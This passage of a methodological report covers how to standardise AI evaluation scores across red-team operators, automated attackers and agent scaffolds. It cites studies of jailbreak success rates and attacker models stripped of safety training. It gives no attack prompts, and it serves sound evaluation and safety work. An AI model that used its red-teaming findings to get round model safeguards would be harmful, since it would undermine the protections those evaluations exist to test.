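|---|---|
| Examples of attacks or topics | 21.7% with, 14.4% without |
| Definitions of harm | 15.1% with, 18.7% without |
| Length | 18.0% short, 14.9% medium, 19.2% long |
| Detail about the harm | 18.3% low, 16.1% medium, 17.3% high |

All four features had a statistically significant effect in a mixed-effects regression that accounted for differences between models, kinds of harm and original instructions. Taken at face value, these results mean that an evaluator who adds examples to the brief between two tests could raise the yield per attempt by half with no change in the model.

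The evidence on examples is weaker than it looks from the number of attacks. The researchers deliberately varied only the kind of harm and the level of detail. Some of the five original texts had examples and others didn't, so the gap between 21.7% and 14.4% could reflect other differences between the texts. Running more attacks wouldn't help, since there would still be only five texts. The effect of detail is better established, but it varied with the kind of harm. For psychological harm, success was lowest at the medium level of detail and highest at the high level. For physical harm, it fell steadily as the brief became more specific, so no single correction factor for a "detailed brief" would suit both.

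Feffer and colleagues conclude that the instructions account for nearly as much variation in success as the choice of model, but this depends heavily on which models they compared. All five targets came from just two model families, and the odds of success against a model one standard deviation more vulnerable than average were only 1.31 times the average. In FAR.AI's test, the odds of success against Grok were almost four times those against Gemini, and no attempt succeeded against two other models. When models differ this much, the instructions probably matter much less than the choice of model.

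The study also had no human participants, and people may ignore or reinterpret a brief that an AI attacker follows closely. Still, standardising the brief takes very little effort. An evaluator should give every operator the same text, record its version number in the run log, with the text itself, and treat a new version like a change of operator.

### When the best testers get the hardest systems

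Team leaders have good reason to put their strongest operators on the best-defended system, where flaws are hardest to find, but this makes operator skill a confounder. Suppose two operators would find the following numbers of flaws per hour.

| | Weaker system | Stronger system |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled operator | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Less skilled operator | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The weaker system yields three times as many flaws as the stronger one, whichever person tests both. If the skilled operator tests the stronger system and the colleague tests the weaker one, the rates are 0.2 and 0.3, so the weaker system appears to yield only 1.5 times as many flaws. If they swap, the rates are 0.1 and 0.6, and it appears to yield six times as many. An evaluator could not detect the distortion from either pair of results alone.

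If each operator has tested only one system, no later analysis can determine whether a difference in scores comes from the systems or the operators, however many hours each operator worked. The same problem can arise when operators choose which systems to test. In a bounty programme, for example, the best operators may choose the systems with the largest rewards, which may also be the best defended.

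Evaluators can separate operator skill from system capability by having operators test some of the same systems. Ideally, each operator tests every system, so that skill affects all the systems alike. If that's too expensive, a chain of shared systems can work. When one operator tests systems A and B and another tests B and C, their results on B allow A and C to be compared. Each link adds error, so a long chain gives only a rough comparison.

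### A rotation plan

Once each operator tests several systems, the order matters as well. In *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?*, Elder, Zahan and colleagues (2022) had student teams on a graduate course use four methods to find security flaws in a medical records system. The students found an average of 2.22 vulnerabilities per hour by exploring freely and 0.69 with scripted manual tests. But they did the exploration at the end of the course, when they already knew the system and had learned more about security. Some of the threefold difference may therefore come from practice. All the teams followed the same order, so the results can't show how much.

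The plan below avoids this for four operators and four models, A to D. Each operator starts on the same calibration target, K, and then works through the models in a different order.

| Operator | Start | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | K | A | B | D | C |
| 2 | K | B | C | A | D |
| 3 | K | C | D | B | A |
| 4 | K | D | A | C | B |

At 10 hours per cell, the plan takes 200 hours. Each model appears once in every position and once immediately after each of the others, an arrangement called a Williams design. The budget, brief and tools should be the same in every cell.

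Total flaw counts can still mislead. Suppose the four models are identical, operator 1 works four times as fast as operators 3 and 4, and operator 2 works twice as fast as they do. Each operator also speeds up by 20% of their starting rate with every new model. Model C then ends up with 17% more flaws than model A, because the fastest operator tested A first and C last. Averaging the logarithms of the counts removes this imbalance exactly, because each operator tests each model once and each model appears once in each position. That method fails if an operator finds no flaws in some cell, but a suitable regression can handle zeros.

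#### Carry-over between models

General practice helps an operator with any later model, but a specific discovery may help with only some. An attack invented for model A may also work on model B. Medical trials that give each patient several drugs can leave a gap for each drug to wear off, but operators can't forget an attack. Already knowing an attack can have a very large effect on resistance scores. AISI's 10-minute result, for example, depended on an attack that was already public.

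In the plan above, for each of B, C and D, two of the four operators test A first. If discoveries on A raise an operator's later success rates by 50%, the geometric means for B, C and D rise by about 22%, while A's doesn't change. A then seems better defended relative to the other models than it is. The rotation can't remove this bias, because no operator tests A after already testing it.

Evaluators can deal with most of the carry-over between models by logging where each attack came from and replaying every successful attack on all four models at the end of the round. The replays show which flaws the models share, regardless of which model the operator tested first. Replay results should go in a separate column because they measure how exposed a model is to known attacks rather than how long a new search takes. Evaluators can also look at the results from the first model each operator tested,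 which contain no carry-over. However, there is only one such result per model, so comparisons between models include the full difference in operator skill.

Operators should keep their findings to themselves until the round ends. In the study by Elder and colleagues, some teams seem to have divided up the system during the exploration task, while in others several members reported the same flaw, so vulnerabilities per hour aren't quite comparable between the two kinds of team. Self-reported hours also need checking. One team claimed to have finished another task in 32 minutes, when the next fastest took 7.5 hours, and the researchers excluded such outliers. They also used many teams because one unusually strong or weak participant could otherwise have biased the result.

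#### Blinding

An operator who knows that a model is supposed to be secure may give up early, or try harder to be the first to break it. Ganguli and colleagues could hide the models' identities because their workers had short conversations through a common interface. That's harder with experts who spend ten hours on a model, since its style and the wording of its refusals may reveal its identity. Evaluators can still hide the model's name from whoever judges success if they also remove it from the transcripts. Requiring operators to use their full budget on every model limits the harm when they do guess which one they're testing.

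### What a calibration target can correct

Everyone in the rotation plan attacks K first, under the same conditions. The results show how the operators compare before they have learned anything from the models under test. They also allow comparison with operators who join in a later round and share no other model with the first group.

K should be a model that the evaluator hosts, with fixed safeguards, because a company can change an online service without notice. It should also be about as hard to break as the systems under test. If every operator breaks K immediately, or none can, the evaluator can't use it to compare their skill.

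When targets differ in difficulty, the predicted expert score also depends on whether the evaluator scales the success rate or the odds. Suppose FAR.AI had used Grok 4.5 to calibrate its expert against random search, and had then tested Gemini 3.1 Pro with random search alone. On Grok, the expert's success rate was 12.2 times that of random search, and multiplying Gemini's 1.8% by that ratio predicts 22% for the expert. Multiplying Gemini's odds by the odds ratio on Grok, 49.8, predicts 48%, much closer to the actual 46%. With only one calibration target, the evaluator has no evidence for choosing between the two methods. A second, harder target would give a rough check on the choice.

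Calibration also takes a long time. If one operator finds six flaws in K in 10 hours and another finds three, the best estimate is that the first is twice as productive. But if the counts follow a Poisson distribution, the 95% interval for that ratio runs from 0.5 to 8, so the first operator may be the less productive of the two. At the same rates, 40 hours each would produce 24 and 12 flaws and narrow the interval to between 1 and 4. A short calibration can reveal very large differences and help the evaluator form balanced groups, but it's too noisy to correct an individual's score.

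This is why rotation should be the main control for operator skill. In a full rotation, skill largely cancels out without anyone having to estimate it, and the calibration results mainly serve as a check. A regression that estimates operator effects can combine the rotation and calibration results.

### Replacing people with a fixed automated attacker

An automated attacker with fixed settings would avoid many of these difficulties. It doesn't carry discoveries from one model to the next unless someone designs it to, and evaluators can run it as often as they like. It also makes small effects easier to detect. Feffer and colleagues could isolate the effect of a brief because they gave all 45 briefs to one attacker with the same settings. But their results show that automation doesn't remove the human operator entirely, since someone still writes the instructions.

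However, a test with a fixed attacker doesn't measure safeguards alone. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs, using language models to carry out four published attack methods. The researchers first removed the attackers' own safety training, because an attacker that refuses would make the target look secure. Each attacker had up to 25 tries at each of 50 harmful requests.

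More capable models were better attackers, and more capable targets were usually harder to break. Panfilov and colleagues measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, and found that success depended on the gap between the two models. They define the gap as the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) of the attacker's exam score minus the log-odds of the target's. For a typical target in their data:

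**log-odds of a successful attack = 1.73 × gap − 0.79**

The table applies this formula to two attackers. The strongest attacker in the study scored about 62% on the exam, so the last column is an extrapolation.

| Target's exam score | Attacker scoring 60% | Attacker scoring 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 65% | 91% |
| 60% | 31% | 71% |
| 80% | 8% | 31% |
| 90% | 2% | 10% |

In the middle column, the attacker stays the same and its success rate falls from 65% to 2% as the targets become more capable. This improvement holds only against that attacker, and real attackers can switch to newer models. If their model always matches the target's capability, the formula gives a 31% success rate every time. An evaluator who froze the attacker would report steadily rising resistance, even though attackers with up-to-date models would find the systems no harder to break.

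Upgrading the attacker makes the score depend on operator skill again. Against a target with an exam score of 80%, switching from the weaker attacker to the stronger one raises the attack success rate from 8% to 31%, even though the target hasn't changed. The formula can't reliably correct for this. Four early models in Meta's Llama series resisted attacks far better than their exam scores predicted, perhaps because of heavier safety training, and Panfilov and colleagues excluded the worst-fitting targets when they derived the typical curve.

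A fixed attacker can also favour some systems over others. Two of the four methods did better on the more robust targets but worse overall. Published methods also become less effective over time because developers tend to block the exact versions that circulate widely, so FAR.AI adapts public jailbreaks instead of copying them. Developers who know which attacker an evaluator uses can also block it specifically.

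Panfilov and colleagues use their curve to forecast that human red-teamers will become less effective as models improve. They treat a person as an attacker with an exam score of 89.8%. This is the weakest step in their argument, because an exam score is a poor measure of how well someone can attack a model. They acknowledge that people carry discoveries from one attack to the next, and that their four methods don't cover everything a human might try. In 2026, AISI's team broke GPT-5.5's safeguards in about six hours, which suggests that skilled people with good tools remain effective.

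Fixed attackers are more useful alongside people than in place of them. An evaluator can keep several frozen attackers of different strengths, so that at least one has a success rate well away from 0% and 100%, and use rotating human operators to look for attacks that the automated ones miss. FAR.AI tested the same sets of candidate jailbreaks on two versions of Grok. The expert's 500 combinations produced ten biological jailbreaks on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, while random search found more jailbreaks overall on the newer version. Because the candidates were the same, a change in operator skill can't explain either result. FAR.AI did raise the limit on reply length between the two tests, but the old limit had cut off fewer than 0.1% of replies.

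## Separating the tools from the model

To measure the effect of operators' tools on scores, evaluators have to run the same model on the same tasks with different tools. Rotating operators across models doesn't remove this effect.

### What counts as tooling

Tooling is everything around the model that an evaluator can change without changing the model itself.

| Part | What it covers |
|---|---|
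| Scaffold | The software that runs the model in a loop, executes its commands, returns errors, and decides when to retry or stop |
| Prompts | Standing instructions and descriptions of the available tools |
| Written procedures | Reusable step-by-step guides to a kind of task, often called skills |
| Context management | Rules for what stays in the model's view when the record of a run grows too long |
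| Token budget | The amount of text the model may read and write in one run |
| Elicitation labour | The hours people spend choosing and tuning everything above |

Elicitation labour is the easiest part to overlook. A log of the final settings doesn't show how many versions the evaluator tried first.

### Comparisons within one model

AISI compared its improved cyber scaffold with its previous best scaffold on the same model. It tested both at several token limits, up to 2.5 million tokens per run, and repeated the tests 15 and 10 times. The new scaffold needed only about 13% of the tokens to match the old one's success rate, and it also raised the success rate by nearly 10 percentage points. AISI changed the command tool, the prompts and the agent's structure together, so the comparison can't show which change helped most. It's also unclear how well the gain would carry over to other tasks.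 AISI says in one place that it tuned the scaffold on separate tasks, but elsewhere it calls the scored tasks its development set.

In February 2026, METR, which measures how long a task AI models can complete, compared coding tools made by the models' own developers with two general scaffolds and found no significant gain from the specialised tools. ReAct, the simpler general scaffold, has the model act, read the result and repeat. In Triframe, copies of the model suggest and rate possible actions, and the scaffold carries out the highest-rated one.

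METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in two scaffolds, ReAct and Anthropic's Claude Code, and GPT-5 in two others, Triframe and OpenAI's Codex. It recalculated the results on many bootstrap samples, which are random redraws of the data. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of samples, which is close to an even split. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, which favors Triframe but is not statistically significant. These percentages don't show how large a difference the test could have missed.

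A shortage of tokens doesn't seem to explain the result, since raising the budget for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely changed the preliminary estimate. METR points out that people mostly use these coding tools interactively, whereas its tasks involve no human. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering more help, although there was no user to respond.

Claude Code did better with the same model elsewhere. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software tasks, in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. For the same model, it is therefore defensible to say either that Claude Code adds nothing or that it adds about ten points, depending on the tasks and the scaffold it replaces.

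### Comparisons across several models

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of general-assistant tasks that involve searching the web and reading files. The scaffolds were ReAct, one that divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater, and one that wrote a full plan before executing it. Each model had three attempts at each of 53 easier (Level 1) and 86 harder (Level 2) questions. The table shows accuracy on the Level 2 questions.

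| Model | ReAct | Planner, actor and rater | Planner, then executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 51% | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 74% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 84% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69% | 75% | 86% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 78% | 82% |

Starace predicted before the study that more capable models would depend less on their scaffold. In a regression covering both levels, however, the two structured scaffolds raised Opus 4.7's log-odds of success by 1.20 and 1.29, multiplying the odds by 3.3 and 3.6. No other model gained more from either scaffold, although Sonnet 4.6 came very close with the first. This doesn't show that scaffolds help the strongest model most, because although Opus 4.7 is the strongest of the three Anthropic models, Gemini and GPT-5.5 both beat it on the harder questions in ReAct.

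These figures leave out 314 attempts by Anthropic models that ended in a technical fault. If those attempts count as failures, the gains for Opus fall to 0.40 and 0.08. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but its direction is clear on the harder questions. The fault affected 43 of Opus's 258 attempts with the planner, actor and rater. Accuracy is 70% if all 43 count as failures and 86% if they all count as successes, both well above ReAct's 56%.

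ReAct also had a different web tool and no text editor, so score differences between it and the other scaffolds could reflect structure, tools or both. The two structured scaffolds had identical tools, so tool differences don't confound the comparison between them. Opus did about equally well in both, Gemini did 11 points better with the executor, and Haiku did 26 points worse with it.

In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found an even larger interaction between model and scaffold. They ran five models in four scaffolds on three benchmarks, and added the developers' own scaffolds for Claude and GPT. For two of the models, the table shows the share of 63 hard command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4 that each solved.

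| Scaffold | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 57.1% | 49.2% | +7.9 |
| openJiuwen | 41.3% | 54.0% | −12.7 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 34.9% | 52.4% | −17.5 |
| PI | 30.2% | 60.3% | −30.2 |

Each model had only one counted run per task. If the runs are independent, the 95% interval for Claude's lead in OpenHands is roughly −9 to 25 points, so that lead could be luck. The 38-point shift between OpenHands and PI has an interval of about 14 to 62 points, which is strong evidence that the scaffolds suit the two models differently. The true shift is probably smaller, because these two scaffolds are the most extreme pair of the four. The developers' own scaffolds weren't reliably better. Claude Code gave Claude its best score on two of the three benchmarks, but Codex never gave GPT its best score.

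Scaffolds can change a per-effort score much more than they change a success rate. GPT-6 Astra solved 60.3% of the Terminal-Bench tasks in PI at $4.66 per task, and 52.4% in DeepSeek Harness at $19.94 per task. Its yield score was about 12.9 solved tasks per $100 in PI and 2.6 in DeepSeek Harness, a fivefold difference. Li and colleagues also cite an earlier comparison in which tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40 between scaffolds, while success rates changed little.

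#### Written procedures

Xue, Akbarpour and colleagues (2026), in *How Effectively Do Security Skills Guide Coding Agents in Vulnerability Detection*, kept the scaffold, Claude Code, fixed and varied the written procedure. They tested 37 public procedures for finding security flaws with four models. They ran each combination of model and procedure on code containing 100 known Linux kernel flaws, for a total of 14,800 runs. A run was fully correct if it identified the right function, statement and type of flaw.

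The share of runs that were fully correct ranged from 3% to 15.75% across procedures and from 5.54% to 20.19% across models. With 400 runs each, the scores of 37 equally good procedures would typically span 6 or 7 percentage points by chance, so the procedures probably differ in quality. The study doesn't report any runs without a procedure, so it can't show whether any of the procedures helped.

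Xue and colleagues then had an automated system revise five of the best procedures by studying their failures, and tested the old and new versions on 100 other flaws. On average, the fully correct share rose from 6.05% to 11.20%. It rose by 9.8 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 5 but only 1.0 for Claude Haiku 4.5, so how much a better procedure helps also depends on the model.

The second set of flaws shows why evaluators need to run old tools on new tasks. Four of the original procedures had scored at least 15% on the first set, but scored only 5% to 7% on the second. Some decline was likely because Xue and colleagues had chosen them for their high scores. But regression to the mean would only have pulled them towards 11%, the average of all 37 procedures, so the second set was probably harder. An evaluator who compared the old versions on the first set with the new versions on the second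 would have concluded that the revisions made these four procedures worse.

### Why the results differ

The effect of a scaffold depends partly on what it replaces. AISI tuned its new scaffold for cyber tasks, while METR compared coding tools built for another purpose with general scaffolds that already worked well. METR's preliminary measurements also suggest that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct and GPT-5 does better in Triframe. If so, METR compared each coding tool with the better of the two general scaffolds for its model.

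Scaffolds also make less difference when a model has little room to improve. On the easier GAIA questions, Opus 4.7 scored between 81% and 84% in all three scaffolds, once the technical faults were left out. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) describes a similar pattern in published results on software repair. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the scaffold, while the much newer Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% in a scaffold of about 100 lines of code and 77.6% in a far richer one.

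For predicting how much a model's score will vary between scaffolds, the difficulty of the tasks for that model is probably a better guide than its general ability. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 office and software tasks, and models with higher average scores varied less between scaffolds (a rank correlation of −0.76). But on Terminal-Bench 4, where the tasks are harder, Claude Opus 5's score varied by 27 points between scaffolds.

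The measured effect of a scaffold also depends on the outcome chosen. In the study by Yao and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average score, which differed little between scaffolds, but the share of tasks it completed in full varied by 9 points. A scaffold that often leaves the last step undone slightly lowers an average that includes partial credit but greatly reduces the number of finished tasks.

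Models have different habits, and a scaffold may compensate for some and not others. Li and colleagues describe how Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, started an image-editing command that never finished. The openJiuwen scaffold stopped the command after five minutes and reported a timeout, and the model then diagnosed the fault and passed the task. In the PI scaffold, which sets no time limit by default, the same kind of command hung until the 40-minute deadline and the run failed. GPT-6 Astra sets its own limits on most of its commands in PI, so the lack of a default limit harms it less.

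### Why one correction factor can't fit every model

An evaluator who changes scaffolds might hope to convert old scores with a single factor. To see when that works, the log-odds of success can be split into parts:

**log-odds = model's ability + scaffold's average effect + interaction**

The interaction is what remains for a given model and scaffold after accounting for the first two parts. A single correction factor adjusts only for the scaffold's average effect, so it works for every model only if the interactions are close to zero.

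Starace's Level 2 results show that converting scores between scaffolds with an average effect can fail badly. Averaged over the five models, switching from ReAct to the planner and executor adds 0.62 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by about 1.87. Applying this factor to Opus's 56% in ReAct predicts 70%, but Opus scored 82%. The same factor predicts 46% for Haiku, which scored 24%. The converted scores put Opus 24 points ahead of Haiku, but its actual lead in the new scaffold was 58 points.

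A common factor also keeps the models in the same order. In the GAIA table, the leader differs between tools. GPT-5.5 leads with ReAct, Opus 4.7 with the planner, actor and rater, and Gemini 3.1 Pro with the planner and executor. Some of these leads are small enough to be luck, but if the order really changes, no single factor can reproduce that change, however precisely the evaluator estimates the factor.

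Averaging over several models can hide how much the scaffold affects each one. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested how well four models followed banking conduct rules in five scaffolds. The scaffolds' average scores ranged only from 87.3% to 92.1%. But Qwen3.8 Flash Next scored 93.6% when a reviewer checked its work and 82.1% when it had to search for the policy, while the scaffold made no detectable difference for another model. A test for interaction between model and scaffold across all four models fell just short of significance (p = 0.07), so this evidence is only suggestive.

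An evaluator can use a model's own results to convert its score between two scaffolds if the model has run in both. Evaluators therefore need to rerun old models in new scaffolds before converting their scores.

### Fixed tools or the best tools

A fixed-tool series uses the same scaffold, prompts, procedures, context rules and token budget for every model, so that only the model changes. However, it measures each model's ability in one scaffold, which may suit some models badly. OpenHands, for example, stops a run when the model repeats the same failing action. In tests by Li and colleagues, this rule ended 55 runs, 48 of them because Kimi K3 kept leaving out a required part of an editing command. In a series that used only OpenHands, this habit would look like a lack of ability.

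A best-tool series gives each model the best tooling the evaluator can find for it at the time. This comes closer to what users and attackers can achieve, but it mixes progress in models with progress in tools. Choosing the best result also inflates the score by chance. If four scaffolds each have a true success rate of 50% and the evaluator tests each on 100 independent tasks, the highest of the four scores will average about 55%. Trying more scaffolds on newer models would therefore produce an upward trend from noise alone.

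Evaluators can avoid this by choosing the scaffold on one set of tasks and scoring it on another. When Yao and colleagues did this, choosing a separate scaffold for each model raised the share of fully completed tasks by only 2.5 to 2.7 points over one shared scaffold, and the average score hardly changed. Picking among ready-made scaffolds may therefore raise scores much less than the largest gaps in a results table suggest, although AISI's experience shows that tuning a scaffold for the task can raise them more.

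The main objection to fixed tools, as to a frozen automated attacker, is that they understate risk because real attackers upgrade. AISI says that tests without bespoke scaffolding may underestimate what models can do in cyberattacks. It also compared SWE-bench results over time for the strongest model in a basic scaffold and for the best outside scaffold available. Historically, the newest model in the basic scaffold didn't match the previous generation's best combination of model and scaffold. The gap between the two series was largest in late 2024 and has since narrowed, but AISI can't tell whether scaffolds now matter less or the benchmark has become too easy.

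The objection is right about risk, but the fixed-tool series is still useful. Someone deciding whether a model is safe to release needs the best-tool result, but the fixed-tool trend helps show whether models themselves have improved. Evaluators should publish both series, so that readers can also see how much improved tools added to the score at each date.

This only works if the evaluator puts equal elicitation effort into every model in the best-tool series, meaning the same staff hours, the same spending on trial runs and the same tuning tasks. According to Starace, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its time-horizon paper, and less on the others. A model with three weeks of tuning will tend to look better than an equally capable one with three days.

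Spending the same number of hours on each model still doesn't guarantee that the tuning is equally good. A team that spends two weeks tuning for each model will probably achieve more with the second, because it has learned from the first. Attackers may also put far more work into the most capable model than into any other. An evaluator worried about the worst case can add a result with as much tuning as the budget allows, but should report it separately from the trend.

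### A models-by-scaffolds test grid

A test grid runs every model in every scaffold, which shows whether the same scaffold correction can safely be applied to all the models. *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) is a good template, and an evaluator could build a smaller version. It ran five models in five scaffolds on 107 medical tasks, with three repeats of each, for 8,025 runs in total. The scaffold and its interaction with the model accounted for about a quarter of the variation in scores.

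1. Choose at least three models, including the oldest and newest in the trend and models from more than one developer. A grid made up of one model family could miss the interaction, as GAIA's results for Gemini and GPT-5.5 suggest.

2. Choose at least three scaffolds, such as a simple loop, a structured general scaffold and the one used for earlier scores. A developer's own scaffold can go in a separate column if it runs only that developer's models.

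3. Fix everything else. Wang and colleagues held constant the tasks, the exact model versions, the software serving the models, the context window, the time limit and the random seeds. If the comparison is about the structure of the scaffold, the tools inside it should also be the same. Reasoning settings need particular care, because the label "high" may mean different amounts of reasoning in different scaffolds.

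4. Divide the tasks into a tuning set and a scoring set. Spend the same number of hours tuning for each model, then freeze all settings before anyone looks at the scoring set.

5. Run each pair at least three times on every scoring task, with the order of the runs mixed. If the evaluator finishes one scaffold before starting the next, a change in the provider's service could look like an effect of the scaffold.

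6. Decide in advance how to treat technical failures, and report the results with and without them. A provider's outage says nothing about the model, but a command that hangs because the scaffold sets no time limit is part of what the grid measures. Wang and colleagues found that scaffolds usually differed more in how often they produced an answer than in accuracy on the questions they all answered, so the two rates should be separate.

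7. For each pair of models, calculate how much a change of scaffold helps one more than the other, in log-odds and in the per-effort score. If the differences are small and their intervals are narrow, one correction with a wider margin of error may be good enough. If they are large, correct each model separately, and leave unconverted any model that has run in only one scaffold.

8. Choose the scaffold for the fixed-tool series. *When Agents Fail* (2026) rates each scaffold by how close it brings every model to that model's best observed score, which is a sensible rule because it avoids a scaffold that suits one model and cripples another. For the best-tool series, choose each model's scaffold on the tuning tasks and report its score on the others.

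9. If the scaffolds differ and the reason matters, switch off one part at a time. Wang and colleagues built a scaffold in which they could separately turn off planning, the summarising of old messages and direct access to tools. They found that hiding tools behind a search function, which is meant to save space in the context window, could instead use more tokens or reduce accuracy.

Detecting interactions requires a fairly large grid. With 100 tasks, three repeats and success rates near 50%, the standard error of each score is about 3 points if the runs are independent. An interaction is the difference between two differences, so it combines the errors of four scores, which doubles the standard error to about 6 points. Interactions smaller than about 11 points would usually not reach statistical significance.

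Three models in three scaffolds would need 2,700 runs at this size. These would cost between $12,600 and $54,000, excluding staff time, at the two per-task costs that Li and colleagues recorded for GPT-6 Astra. An evaluator who can't afford this can still run each model in one alternative scaffold, which Starace recommends as a cheap way to check whether a headline score depends heavily on the tools.

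## Fitting a mixed-effects model to standardise the scores

Rotations and test grids are rarely completed. An operator may leave halfway through, or a scaffold may cost too much to run on every model, so the evaluator has scores for only some combinations of conditions. A regression can combine these scores and convert them to one reference condition, which is a fixed mix of operators, tools, tasks and budget.

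Fisheries scientists made this conversion by hand before they used regressions. *Standardizing catch and effort data* (Maunder and Punt, 2004) describes how they chose one vessel as the standard and converted every other vessel's time into standard days. This corrects false trends like the one in the staffing example, where the mix of experts and novices changed. Suppose one fisher catches 2 tonnes a day and another catches 1, and the first fisher's share of the effort falls from 80% to 20% while the stock stays the same. The raw catch per day falls from 1.8 to 1.2 tonnes. With the first fisher as the standard, each of the second fisher's days counts as half a day, so 100 days of fishing become 90 standard days at the start and 60 at the end, and the catch per standard day is 2 tonnes both times.

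The method needs a vessel that stays in the fishery for many years, and Maunder and Punt note that it doesn't extend easily to several factors. AI evaluators often change operators, tools and tasks at once, so they need a regression.

### The equation for counts

For a yield score, the regression predicts the number of successes in each test:

**log(expected successes) = baseline + model + task + operator + tool + (model × tool) + β × log(effort)**

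Here "model" means the AI model. The regression estimates a separate number for each model, task, operator and tool. It is the earlier relation between effort, efficiency and the quantity of interest, with efficiency split into its sources and logarithms taken so that the factors add instead of multiplying. A term of 0.69 doubles the expected successes, because e^0.69 is about 2. The model × tool term is the interaction.

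The evaluator should enter successes and hours separately instead of dividing one by the other, as Maunder and Punt recommend for catches recorded as individual fish. One success in 2 hours and 20 successes in 40 hours give the same ratio, but the longer test is much stronger evidence. Using counts also avoids having to take the logarithm of zero, which is undefined. Some analysts get round this by adding a small constant to every score, but their results then depend on the constant.

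If β is 1, successes are proportional to effort. Candy (2004), in *Modelling catch and effort data using generalised linear models, the Tweedie distribution*, fixed β at 1 in a similar equation for catches of Patagonian toothfish. If β is 0.7, doubling the effort multiplies successes by only 2^0.7 ≈ 1.6. An evaluator can estimate β only if the hours vary under otherwise similar conditions. If each newer model were also tested for longer, diminishing returns would look much like better defences. Using equal hours in every cell avoids this problem, because the effort term is then the same for all models.

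The simplest count regression uses the Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. In their 2024 guide to good practice, *Catch per unit effort modelling for stock assessment*, Hoyle, Campbell and colleagues say that real catches rarely meet this condition, and suggest the negative binomial distribution when the variance exceeds the mean. Counts of security flaws will often need it too, because finding one flaw can quickly lead to several similar ones.

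### Equations for fixed budgets and first successes

When each run either succeeds within its budget or fails, the usual choice is a logistic regression:

**log-odds of success = baseline + model + task + operator + tool + (model × tool) + γ × log(budget)**

The terms now multiply the odds, so they aren't comparable with those in the count equation. Suppose an operator finds successes at a constant rate, and a new tool doubles that rate. If the chance of success was 5%, it rises to 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%, and the odds roughly double. If it was 80%, it rises to 96%, and the odds increase sixfold. The tool would therefore seem to interact strongly with the AI model, even though it doubles the rate in both cases.

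An evaluator who believes in a constant rate can use a different transformation. The chance of success within a budget is then p = 1 − e^(−rate × budget), which rearranges to:

**log(−log(1 − p)) = log(rate) + log(budget)**

Statisticians call the left-hand side the complementary log-log. If it replaces the log-odds, each term again multiplies the rate, and the coefficient of log budget should be 1. This may not always fit better, because in FAR.AI's test the expert's advantage over random search, measured in odds, was almost the same on two models. The evaluator should try both and see which needs smaller interactions.

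For a resistance score, the outcome is the effort spent before the first success. The regression describes the hazard rate:

**log(hazard after effort t) = baseline(t) + model + task + operator + tool + (model × tool)**

The baseline hazard can change with t, so this version doesn't need a constant rate. A positive term means a faster breach and so a lower resistance score. If the hazard is constant, an operator term of 0.69 halves the expected effort. A censored run still counts as evidence because it contributes the probability of getting that far without a success.

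Ordinary software for count models can fit this equation. The evaluator splits each run where its phase changes and treats each piece as a separate test with 0 or 1 successes. For example, a run with 10 hours of learning and a breach 15 hours later becomes two rows, one with 0 successes in 10 hours and one with 1 success in 15 hours. The baseline has a separate value for each phase.

Operator terms are especially important here because pooling fast and slow operators without them makes the hazard seem to fall, just as pooling easy and hard systems does.

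### Partial pooling

An evaluator can estimate each operator's term independently, as a fixed effect, or treat operators as draws from a common distribution centred on zero, as random effects. A mixed-effects model contains both kinds. Random effects pull each operator's estimate towards the average, and they pull hardest on operators with little data. In the simplest case:

**pooled estimate = raw estimate × τ² / (τ² + s²)**

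Here τ is the standard deviation of the operators' true effects and s is the standard error of the raw estimate, both on the log scale.

Suppose τ is 0.5, and a new operator finds 4 flaws where an average one would find 2. Her raw effect is log 2 = 0.69. With so few flaws, its standard error is about 1/√4 = 0.5, and the weight is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5. The pooled effect is 0.35, so she is estimated to be 1.4 times as productive as average, rather than twice. If she had found 40 flaws where an average operator would find 20, the standard error would be about 0.16, the weight 0.91 and the pooled estimate 1.9 times. It makes sense to shrink the estimate more when the sample is small, because an extreme result from a short test is usually partly due to luck.

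The regression estimates τ from the data. In Candy's data on 54 longline vessels it was 0.25, so a vessel one standard deviation above average caught about 29% more. When Candy left out the vessel effects, the yearly catch rates were quite similar but looked much more precise. An AI evaluator would make the same mistake by treating a thousand attempts by four people as a thousand independent results.

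AISI has built partial pooling into *HiBayES*, its software for AI evaluations (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025). Evaluation data are nested, with repeats within questions and questions within subject areas, and several models answer the same questions. Luettgau and colleagues object to the common practice of averaging the scores and comparing models with a t-test, because averaging discards the variation between repeats and questions. HiBayES fits regressions like those above to the individual results and gives a probability distribution for every effect. The effects can include scaffolds, prompts and other elicitation conditions.

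The UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* page describes three trials of the software. The first tested one model on several benchmarks with different numbers of questions, a case that t-tests handle poorly. The second compared two models and found much the same differences as t-tests did, but described their uncertainty more fully. The third ran four models on the GAIA assistant tasks at different levels of reasoning effort, and more effort improved some models' results.

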